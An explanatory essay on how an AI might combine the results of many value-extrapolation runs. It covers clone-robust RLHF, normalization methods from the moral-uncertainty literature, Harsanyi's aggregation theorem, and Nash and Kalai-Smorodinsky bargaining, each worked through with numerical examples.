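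Copies can also affect rules that use numerical scores. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories score four options, and each theory's scores have a variance of 54. Replacing the last option with two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Rescaling the theories to equal variance would then reduce the second theory's influence, although the scores themselves haven't changed. Using a measure over the options prevents this, as does rescaling by the gap between the best and worst scores, which doesn't require a measure.

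### Clone-robust AI training

AI developers face a version of this problem when they turn people's comparisons of answers into scores for training a language model. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study what happens when the data contain near-copies of answers. The answers correspond to options and the people comparing them to endpoints, so the paper does not address duplicate runs.

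"Clone-Robust AI Alignment" proves that the standard RLHF algorithm is not robust to near-copies. The algorithm ranks answers much as the Borda count does, so an answer rises if the data contain many answers that it beats, even if those are near-copies of one another. The paper's alternative gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

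An example is a square with answers at three of its corners. The answers at the two opposite corners each have a weight of 0.375, and the one between them has 0.25. Adding a near-copy close to one of the opposite corners reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only a little more than the 0.375 the original had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, adding an answer close enough to one already in the data changes the existing scores by as little as one likes, and the two near-copies get nearly equal scores. The proof assumes that the data reflect how often people really prefer each answer to each other one, and that nobody values two close answers very differently.

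They also tried both algorithms on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard algorithm's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted algorithm's scores stayed roughly the same. This was one constructed case, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. They note that other weightings could work.

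Assuming that an endpoint values similar options similarly would be risky when the options are whole futures. Two descriptions of C might differ only in a technical detail that determines whether the digital minds are conscious. A similarity measure based on wording would treat them as near-copies, but for E2, which values total happiness, one could be the best possible future and the other worthless.

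### Detecting an inflated result

A designer who favours A could start more runs from outlooks that tend to end at E1, perhaps by rewording one starting prompt forty times. Under the Borda count, the designer could also list three slightly different versions of A but only one of each rival future. Neither step requires falsifying a run, and both can happen by accident.

The simplest protection is to fix the starting points, the number of runs for each, and the list of options before anyone sees an endpoint. The designer should also keep a record of every run, including discarded ones, since deleting unwelcome runs has the same effect as copying welcome ones. Someone else can then recount the runs with one vote per person or per starting point. This recount would show if E1's runs came from four people.

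An auditor can remove each option in turn and check whether the winner among the remaining options changes. A change shows which options deserve a closer look, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a distinct option can also affect the result. The auditor can also add near-copies and count how many it takes to change the winner. In the four-endpoint example, two are enough under the Borda count, but ranked pairs and Schulze's method would still elect B however many copies were ranked just below C.

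## Putting strengths of preference on a common scale

The voting rules discussed so far do not use the numbers in the four-endpoint example. A rule that used them would first need a way to compare a point on E1's scale with a point on E2's.

### Expected value across endpoints

The simplest such rule treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. It multiplies each endpoint's score for an option by the endpoint's weight, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest total. Writers on moral uncertainty call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

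The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a case that favours maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Suppose you have 49% credence that animals of some species matter morally, and you could slightly benefit a human by massively harming those animals. The action is probably right, so a rule that counts only the probability of being right recommends it. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can recommend against it, because the possible wrong is so much larger than the possible benefit.

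If we apply this rule to the four-endpoint example without changing the scores, the totals are 4.24 for A, 4.66 for B, 5.68 for C and about 10,000 for D, the long shot. D wins only because E4's scores run to a million, even though E4 accounts for just one run in a hundred. If we divided E4's scores by a million, they would still describe the same endpoint, but C would win.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes one theory that values only happiness and another that values only virtue. Neither theory weighs happiness against virtue, so neither gives a rate for converting between them.

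Some philosophers look for values that theories share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does. They can treat a unit of welfare as equally valuable on both views, which puts the views on one scale. E2 and E3 might be comparable this way, since both value happy minds, but E1 and E2 have less in common. The attempt to compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism by the value of saving a life showed that even agreement on particular cases may not be enough.

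Others propose a universal scale of moral strength, on which every theory places every option. Two theories could then agree about every choice and differ only in how much everything matters. It is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other. Extrapolation runs wouldn't provide any if they revealed only which lotteries each endpoint would choose.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

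In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding scores, now known as his aggregation theorem. He assumed that each person's evaluations, and the overall evaluation, obey expected-utility theory, so that each has a numerical scale defined by lotteries. He also assumed a Pareto principle for lotteries, by which a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall evaluation must be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

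Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. An apple scores *a* for Ann, and a strawberry scores *s* for Bob. On the overall scale, giving both people bananas scores 1 and giving both coconuts scores 0. To find the overall score *x* of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, we compare two coin tosses:

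- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each person has the same chances in both coin tosses, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. The first is worth *x*/2. In the second, if the coin lands heads, Bob gets a coconut and Ann gets an apple, which for her is as good as a chance *a* of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If *w* is the overall score of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, heads is therefore worth *aw*. By the same reasoning, tails is worth *sv*, where *v* is the overall score of giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut. Since the two coin tosses are equally good, *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

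The argument shows that the overall score is a sum, but it doesn't determine the multipliers *w* and *v*. An evaluation that sets *w* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1 meets every assumption. For endpoints, the corresponding multiplier combines the endpoint's weight with the size of its units, and counting runs determines only the weight. In the four-endpoint example, each future is some endpoint's favourite, so we can make any of the four futures win by making the units of the endpoint that favours it large enough.

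Amartya Sen described Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical import, because they show that an evaluation can be written as a sum without showing that the sum measures anything that matters. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a ranking of riskless outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. They prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This answers part of Sen's criticism but does not determine the weights.

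*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition. It argues that an AI that does anything other than maximize a weighted sum, such as giving extra value to equality, risks making a choice that everyone opposes. If some people have enormously strong preferences, the post suggests multiplying their scores by a small number. The theorem permits this but doesn't determine how small the number should be.

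A commenter on the post questions whether the combined values should obey expected-utility theory. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would do better with a fair coin toss, so an AI that must leave neither worse off than fighting has to prefer the toss to a guarantee of either outcome. An expected-utility maximizer cannot prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. The agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner, but that AI would not have their joint preference for a fair chance.

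The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. People who disagree about the facts may all favour a lottery for incompatible reasons. This is less of a problem for extrapolated endpoints, because an AI can apply its own best estimates of the facts to all of them.

### Six ways to set the scales

Statistical normalization rescales each endpoint's scores so that all endpoints have the same spread, according to a chosen measure of spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six versions. For each measure, the table gives the spread of each endpoint's original scores over the four futures. Dividing an endpoint's scores by their spread puts them on the common scale.

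| Method | What becomes equal | E1 and E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst | 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Max-mean | Best score minus mean | 6.5 | 5 | 750,000 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst score | 3.5 | 5 | 250,000 |
| Variance | Standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 3.9 | 4.5 | 433,000 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the median | 3 | 4.5 | 250,000 |
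| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two options | 5.3 | 6.3 | 500,000 |

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories. Sen mentioned mean-min and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned max-mean to show that range normalization has alternatives that look just as fair. The other three methods were new to this debate.

After normalization, the weighted totals for two of the methods are:

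| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.43 | −0.73 |

In the range totals, each endpoint's worst option scores 0. In the variance totals, each endpoint's mean score is 0, so some totals are negative. The choice of zero does not affect the winner.

C, the happy future, wins under both methods, although 64 of the 100 runs rank B above C. Under range normalization, E1's runs put B ahead of C by 0.3 and E3's by 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.14. E2's runs put C ahead by 0.7, or 0.25 after weighting. C also wins under the other four methods, but mean-min and mean absolute deviation rank A second instead of B. D does badly under all six because E4 now has a scale of ordinary size and only 1% of the weight.

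### Giving every endpoint an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. To show how a method can violate this principle, they compare two forms of utilitarianism, one concerned with total well-being and the other with average well-being. Suppose we set the stakes equal for both theories in a world with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then far larger for the total view, so it determines almost every decision even if we think it unlikely. If we instead set the stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every decision.

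They then test the methods on four kinds of theory. A top-heavy theory scores most options near the top of its scale and a few far below. A bottom-heavy theory does the reverse. Suppose the top-heavy theory scores nine of ten options 10 and the other 0, while the bottom-heavy theory scores one option 10 and the other nine 0. These are mirror images, so an even-handed method should treat a gap of 10 as equally important in both. But the best score is 1 above the mean in the top-heavy theory and 9 above it in the bottom-heavy one. Max-mean normalization therefore makes the top-heavy theory's gap nine times as important, and mean-min does the opposite. The other four methods treat the two theories alike.

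Bipolar and outlier theories are a problem for range normalization. A bipolar theory puts nearly all options at one of two levels, such as permissible and forbidden. An outlier theory scores most options about the same, with a few extremely good or bad exceptions. If both are scaled from 0 to 10, many choices involve the full 10-point difference for the bipolar theory, but very few do for the outlier theory.

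Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad under absolutism as the drop from the best of those outcomes to the worst is under utilitarianism. Saving a family of four covers about one five-billionth of the utilitarian scale. Under range normalization, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

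Variance, mean absolute deviation and mean absolute difference all reduce the bipolar theory's advantage, but by different amounts. Suppose a bipolar theory scores five options 10 and five 0, while an outlier theory scores eight options 5, one 10 and one 0. Compared with range normalization, variance makes the outlier theory's gaps count about 2.2 times as much relative to the bipolar theory's, mean absolute difference 2.8 times, and mean absolute deviation 5 times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that intuition doesn't show which is right, so they turn to mathematics.

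### Two definitions of equal say

Their first definition treats an endpoint's scores as coordinates, so E1 is the point (10, 3, 0, 1). Endpoints that score every option the same have no influence, and they all lie on one line. An endpoint's influence is its distance from that line.

The result depends on how we measure distance. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the point on the line nearest to E1 is (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5), and the distance is √61, or about 7.8. With four options this distance is always twice the standard deviation, so equal distances require equal variances. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate (city-block distance), equal say requires equal mean absolute deviations. If we count only the largest difference, equal say requires equal ranges. These three distances belong to an infinite family, in which only Euclidean distance treats all directions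 in the space alike. That makes it mathematically attractive, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that it is not obviously the right distance for this purpose.

The second definition comes from voting power, the probability that a vote is decisive when we know nothing about the other votes. If credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount, the chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on the theory's normalized scale. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, then theories have equal say when this gap, averaged over all pairs of options, is the same for each theory. This average is the mean absolute difference.

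But a theory gains more from changing some decisions than others. If we multiply the chance of each reversal by what the theory gains from it, the gap enters both factors, so we add up squared gaps and get the variance. This works only if we measure the gains on the same scale that the method uses to make decisions.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because they think the most natural version of each definition leads to it, and because it is the only method that both definitions can support. MacAskill and colleagues are more confident, but their book presents only the versions that lead to variance.

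Counting gains as well as chances seems reasonable, since being decisive matters little when the stakes are low. The assumption of ignorance is harder to accept for extrapolation. The proof assumes that any option is as likely as any other to be ahead before the extra credence is added, and that an option's presence in a decision doesn't depend on which others are there. But an AI that has finished its runs knows the endpoints, their weights and the options. Endpoints that have equal influence on average across possible situations may still have unequal influence over the one decision the AI has to make.

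### Hopeless options that change the winner

All six methods depend on which options are listed. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is choosing between four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
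|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is Pareto-dominated because the vegan leaflets are better on the first theory and equally good on the second. It seems the application should make no difference to Abdullah's choice among the other three.

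Suppose he gives the two theories equal weight. Without the migraine research, the theories have standard deviations of 4.1 and 4.5, and variance normalization selects the disease project, with a total of 0.30 against −0.09 for the leaflets and −0.20 for cash. Adding the migraine research raises the first theory's standard deviation to 28.4 and the second's only to 4.8. After normalization, the first theory's gaps between the other three applications are close to zero, and cash wins by 0.75 to 0.73. Range normalization also switches from the disease project to cash.

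The same thing can happen in the four-endpoint example. Suppose the AI adds a fifth future full of misery, which E2 scores at −10 and the other endpoints score at 0. C dominates it, so no endpoint would choose it over C. But E2's strong dislike of it means that E2's scores now range from −10 to 10, so after normalization E2's preferences among the good futures, including its preference for C over A, count for less. A, the human future, now wins under both range and variance normalization.

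Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option dominates. This restores the disease project in Abdullah's case and C in the four-endpoint example. But the fix is fragile, because a single endpoint with very little weight can keep an option from being dominated. If just one of E1's forty runs had ended up liking the miserable future best, that future would count toward the spread again and A would win. The fix also doesn't remove exact copies, since neither of two identical options dominates the other.

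It is also debatable whether a dominated option is always irrelevant. The score of −50 shows that, for the theory on which all species count, the gaps between the other three applications are small compared with what could be at stake. Methods that normalize over all the decisions someone might face, instead of one at a time, deliberately use this information. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that the result still shouldn't depend on whether those decisions include dominated options.

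### How much each option counts

Like the Borda count, variance normalization needs a measure over the options so that splitting one option into several doesn't change the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the credence that person would give each option before seeing any evidence. The prior stays fixed as the person learns, so the normalization doesn't shift from one decision to the next. But people's priors may differ, and an AI combining a hundred people's endpoints would need a single prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is any principled way to choose a measure.

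Sophie's case shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and utilitarianism puts every option in the middle of its scale except for a share *q* at each extreme, ten billion lives away. Under variance normalization, Sophie may lie to save four people only if *q* is below about 2 in 10¹⁶. Under mean absolute deviation, she may lie if *q* is below about 1 in 100 million. The thresholds differ because variance squares distances, so even very rare extremes can dominate it. Variance normalization therefore avoids the absurd result only if the measure gives almost no share to the best and worst possible worlds. Theories with no upper or lower limit raise further problems.

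Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes his earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, which found no method clearly superior in every way. He rates range normalization best on formal properties, though he calls it the dumbest method. It treats a theory and its exact opposite alike, and copying an option doesn't affect it.

Unlike normalizing by variance or mean absolute difference, range normalization is also unaffected by irrelevant distinctions between situations. Suppose an AI will learn which of several situations it is in before it acts, and one of them involves a proposal written in either blue or black ink. No endpoint cares about the colour, so it shouldn't matter whether we count this as one situation or two. But if we count it as two, the AI can plan a different action for each colour. Good and bad actions then partly average out across its possible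 plans, which halves the variance from this situation. With ten colours, the variance would fall to a tenth. For an endpoint whose stakes all lay in that situation, variance normalization would then make every gap about three times as important. The range stays the same, because the best plan still takes the best action for every colour and the worst plan takes the worst.

Armstrong nevertheless finds max-mean more appealing, because it compares the best plan with a random one, and an agent's purpose is roughly to improve on a random plan. He sees no good reason for the worst possible plan to affect the scale, as it does in range normalization, and worries that its influence could leave an AI open to extortion.

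Commenters on the post suggest other scales. One scale gives a dollar the same value under every theory, which keeps the comparison close to real decisions, but the commenter who proposed it then found a flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns, each dollar is worth more under that theory when it gets fewer dollars. Keeping the value of a dollar equal would then mean shrinking the theory's scale, so it would get even fewer dollars, until it had none.

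Another suggestion is to weight each option by the chance that a theory drawn at random would choose it. In the four-endpoint example, the futures would get shares of 40%, 24%, 35% and 1%, and C would win under variance normalization. C still wins if we add the miserable future, which gets no share, or 1% if one run prefers it. However, this method gives endpoints with little support more influence. The single run at E4 adds about 0.10 to D's total instead of 0.02, because an option with a 1% share contributes little to E4's standard deviation. In general, if no other endpoint favours the same option, an endpoint with little support adds roughly the square root of its weight to that option's total.

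### Whether a theory can be treated unfairly

Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake, representing it that way does it no injustice. In reply, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for normalization. It could describe how theories really compare, in which case the objection is strong (the three of them disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare). It could deliberately depart from the true comparison to stop theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision. Or it could provide a workable scale when there is no true comparison. In this last case, it makes no sense to say that one theory's stakes are really lower than another's, so giving them equal say doesn't misrepresent anything.

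For extrapolation, the strength of the objection depends on what the endpoints represent. If they represent different people, those people are owed fairness, and equal say resembles giving each person one vote. But people can differ in how much they care. Suppose one person's extrapolated values give them a mild preference among possible futures, while another's give them a deep conviction about which is best. If the options spread out in a similar way on both scales, any of the six methods will treat the two preferences as equally strong. The second person could reasonably call this unfair, although giving stronger preferences more weight would reward anyone whose values happened to be intense.

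If all the runs start from one person and their endpoints are evidence, no one is wronged when an endpoint gets less influence. Equal say is then a way to avoid favouring an endpoint through an arbitrary choice of units, which is a reason to use it only until something better is available. If several endpoints shared a value that provided a stable exchange rate, the person would have good reason to use that rate, even if one endpoint then decided most questions.

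## Bargaining between endpoints

Adding normalized scores can select an option that ranks last at some endpoint. In the four-endpoint example, C, the happy future, won under all six normalization methods despite ranking last in 40 of the 100 runs. People with 40% of the influence would refuse such an agreement if they could do better without it. Economists allow for these refusals in bargaining theory, where they start from what each party would get without an agreement and look for an outcome that improves on this for everyone.

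### The weighted Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of some parties, the outcomes they could agree on (usually including lotteries), and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they don't agree. Nash gave the problem a general mathematical treatment in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and his solution is still the standard one. Among the outcomes that leave no party below the disagreement point, it selects the one with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point.

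Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to moral uncertainty by treating theories as the parties. Because credences differ, they raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence. For endpoints with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the quantity to maximize is

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × …,

where *u*₁(*x*) is the first endpoint's score for outcome *x* and *d*₁ is its score for the disagreement point.

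This solution needs no common scale. Multiplying all of E1's scores by 1,000 multiplies its gain from every outcome by 1,000, so every product grows by a factor of 1,000^0.4 and the order of the outcomes stays the same. If we add a constant to E1's scores, the constant cancels out when we subtract *d*₁. Splitting an endpoint into identical endpoints that share its weight doesn't change the solution either. If two identical endpoints each have a weight of 0.2 and a gain of *g*, they contribute *g*^0.2 × *g*^0.2 = *g*^0.4, the same as a single endpoint with a weight of 0.4.

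Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Raising an endpoint's gain from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10, and the solution tends to give every endpoint something.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two theories and three options, whose scores under the two theories are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution selects the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the weighted scores without normalizing them selects the compromise over the same range, so the two methods differ only outside it. If the first theory has a weight of 0.8, adding the scores selects (1, 0), while the Nash solution selects a lottery with a one-third chance of (1, 0) and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

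If the only options are the two extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Nash solution is a lottery that picks each theory's favourite with probability equal to that theory's weight.

### How the disagreement point decides the result

The choice of disagreement point, or fallback, replaces the choice of scale and can matter just as much. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), describes the fallback as something a designer must specify for each agent but usually leaves implicit. The table gives the Nash solution to the four-endpoint example for several fallbacks, as the percentage chance of each future.

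| Disagreement point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each endpoint's worst outcome, no lotteries | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Each endpoint's worst outcome, lotteries allowed | 42 | 0 | 57 | 1 |
| The same, with a miserable fifth future on the list | 44 | 54 | 0 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 40 | 24 | 35 | 1 |
| Inaction, if it leads to A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, if it leads to a collapse that E1 dreads | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

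The first row uses a point at which every endpoint gets the score of its worst option, which is 0 for all four. This point need not correspond to any single outcome, and here it doesn't. If the AI must choose one of the four futures, B, the shared future, wins with a product of about 4. Each of the other futures is some endpoint's worst, so its product includes a factor of 0 and is therefore 0. If even one run had ranked B last, every product would have been 0 and the rule would have given no answer.

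If the designer allows lotteries, B goes from being the certain choice to having no chance, even though no weight or score changes. E1 and E2 both score B at 3, but a fair coin toss between A and C would be worth 5 to each. The best lottery gives E1 about 4.2 and E2 about 5.7. E3, which scores B at 10, gets only 5.6.

The third row adds the dominated, misery-filled future from the discussion of normalization, which lowers E2's fallback to −10. Every real option is now a large gain for E2, so further improvements for E2 count for less. The chance of C, which E2 ranks highest, falls from 57% to zero.

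We can avoid this by taking each endpoint's worst score only among options that no other option dominates, which restores the second row. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer this version for the same reason. Normalization can be repaired in the same way, so neither approach has an advantage here.

The random dictator point is the lottery from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, which picks an endpoint with probability proportional to its weight and then selects that endpoint's highest-ranked option. It seems a fair fallback, and bargaining could then look for an option that every endpoint ranks above the lottery. In the three-option case with equal weights, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each theory, and the compromise is worth more to both.

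In the four-endpoint example, no such improvement exists. Multiplying E1's scores by 33, E2's by 17, E3's by 20 and E4's by 0.0003 makes the scores for each of the four futures add up to 350, apart from differences of less than a thousandth that a slight adjustment of the multipliers removes. Every lottery over the futures therefore has the same total, so none can give one endpoint more without giving another less. The Nash solution is then the random dictator lottery.

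The same argument applies to any other lottery over these futures. Whichever lottery the designer names as the fallback will also be the outcome of bargaining.

Inaction as the fallback when bargaining fails fits the caution of coherent extrapolated volition. If people would stay roughly as they are without the AI's help, inaction leads to A, which is E1's first choice. E1 can then veto every alternative, so the result is A even though 60 of the 100 runs prefer B.

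Inaction could also lead to a collapse of civilization. Suppose E1 scores the collapse at −100 and the other endpoints score it at 0. Compared with the collapse, A is worth 110 to E1 and C is worth 100, so E1 has little to gain by holding out for A. The result is C with a probability of 98%, although E1 still ranks C last among the four futures. In human bargaining, too, a party that badly needs an agreement tends to get poor terms. With some disagreement points, the Nash solution can even follow an endpoint that has only 1% of the weight.

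### What could justify a disagreement point

When a union and an employer negotiate, there is a fact about what would happen if the talks failed. Extrapolated values don't negotiate, and an AI that computes the Nash solution never faces a breakdown. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about moral theories, whose bargaining is only a metaphor. They conclude that the task is to pick whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining theory give satisfactory answers.

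That is uncomfortable, because the theory was supposed to help us find satisfactory answers, and a designer who adjusts the fallback until B wins has no more reason to choose B than before.

There is a better justification when the runs start from different people. Those people could pursue their values without a shared AI, by competing, trading or leaving one another alone, and the disagreement point could be a forecast of how that would go. They would all have an obvious reason to accept an agreement that improves on the forecast for everyone. But the forecast would reflect existing differences in power. If the people behind E1 controlled most of the world's resources, they would start in a strong position regardless of how many runs reached E1. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, instead start the bargaining from a division of resources in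 proportion to credence.

Real parties might also make threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) discusses a disagreement point that Nash proposed in 1953, at which each party has chosen its fallback action to improve its terms. An agreement reached from this point can leave a party worse off than if everyone had simply pursued their own aims. Treutlein suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. Simulating such threats would favour endpoints whose values permit great harm, which seems a bad basis for combining them.

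Even with a fair fallback, some agents may do better by leaving the bargain. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents would each get 3 on their own. The Nash solution gives them about 4.3, 4.3 and 5.7. But the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, because the third benefits from their help and has little to offer in return. This matters if groups of people could build separate AIs, but much less if one AI will act for all of them even if some would rather leave.

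When all the runs start from one person, it is hard to say what disagreement would mean. The random dictator point is perhaps the least arbitrary choice of disagreement point, since it uses only the endpoints and their weights. Bargaining has a more basic problem if the endpoints are evidence about a right answer, because nothing in the Nash solution implies that its result is the most likely to be correct. Nobody would combine a hundred thermometer readings by calculating how much each one gains over a fallback.

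### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms leads to a different solution for two parties. That solution measures each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that party could get, and selects the best outcome at which these fractions are equal.

Suppose two endpoints have equal weights, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the options are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.9) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is (0.5, 0.9), with a product of 0.45. Each endpoint's best possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution must give them equal scores. It is a lottery with about a 29% chance of the first option and a 71% chance of the second, worth 0.64 to each endpoint. Compared with the Nash solution, the second endpoint's score falls by 0.26 and the first's rises by 0.14. This change is attractive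 if we care about equal progress towards each endpoint's ideal, and less so if we care about the total.

The two solutions differ on Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the agreed outcome to stay the same when other options are removed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates this axiom. If we replace the option (1, 0) with one worth (0.64, 0.64), the old solution is still available, but the first endpoint's best possible gain drops to 0.64. The new solution is about (0.54, 0.83), which is worse for the first endpoint only because that endpoint lost an option it wasn't getting anyway.

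Kalai and Smorodinsky use an axiom of monotonicity instead. It implies that if the list of options grows while each party's best possible result stays the same, neither party should end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this. For example, if the options are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), adding a fourth worth (1, 0.65) moves the Nash solution from (0.7, 0.7) to the new option, and the second endpoint's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises from 0.7 to about 0.74 for both.

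For a fixed list of options, neither axiom seems essential. Weights are a bigger problem, because the usual form of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't include them and adding copies of a party doesn't increase its influence. Treutlein gives an example in which three agents must divide a surplus of 1 and two of them share a goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and half to the third agent. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds, the same total the two agents would get if they had separate goals.

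In the four-endpoint example, with each endpoint's worst outcome as the fallback, every endpoint must reach the same fraction of its best possible gain, and the highest fraction they can all reach is 35%. E4 places almost no value on any option except D, the long shot, so D needs a 35% chance. A and C get 30% each and B gets 5%. The one run at E4 therefore has as much influence as the 40 at E1.

### Risk aversion and the coin toss

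The Nash solution is averse to moral risk, meaning it favours options that do fairly well under every theory over options that do very well under one and badly under another. Suppose two equally weighted theories have comparable scores and a disagreement point of (0, 0). One action has an expected score of 1.5 under both theories. Another scores 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second. The two actions tie if the scores are added. Their products, with each gain raised to the power of one half, are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the Nash solution favours the first action.

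Many people share this attitude when they give to charity. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, James is dividing a fixed budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. On one theory he finds plausible, fighting poverty is far more valuable per dollar, and on another, improving animal welfare is. Suppose neither theory implies diminishing returns to spending. If James adds scores, he should spend everything on one cause, unless the totals are exactly equal. Under the Nash solution, with the worst outcomes as the fallback, he should divide the money in proportion to his credences in the two theories.

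But it also allows him to toss a coin weighted by his credences and give the whole budget to the winner. Each theory's expected score is the same as if he had divided the money, and the Nash solution depends only on expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the toss. The Nash solution therefore allows the division these people want, but apparently not for the reason they want it.

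They consider the defence that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the total would almost certainly be divided in about the right proportions. They reply that this solves a coordination problem between donors, when the question was how one person should decide. The defence fails for the four futures because the lottery is held only once. A 42% chance of A and a 57% chance of C will produce either a world of humans or, more probably, a galaxy of digital minds without humans. An AI could exclude lotteries, but it would then lose the mathematical properties that depend on them, and the result would change from a lottery without B to B for certain.

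This preference for lotteries also conflicts with expected-utility theory, as it did for the agents who wanted paperclips and staples. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution maximizes a social preference that obeys the theory's axioms. They derive range normalization instead and also apply it to bargaining. The conflict is less troubling if the endpoints stand for people who prefer a fair draw.

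In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge the Nash solution inferior to at least one version of adding normalized scores. Their reasons are the coin toss and the way the result can change when several decisions are treated as one. They think the best case for the Nash solution is that it gives less power to theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes. In the abstract of the published article (2024), they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

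### The argument from evidential cooperation

Treutlein reaches the opposite conclusion for a different problem. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that agents too far apart to interact can still cooperate. If the universe is large enough, it may contain agents who reason much as we do but have other values. Our decision to help them would be evidence that they have decided to help us. For this to work, the agents must all settle on the same compromise without communicating.

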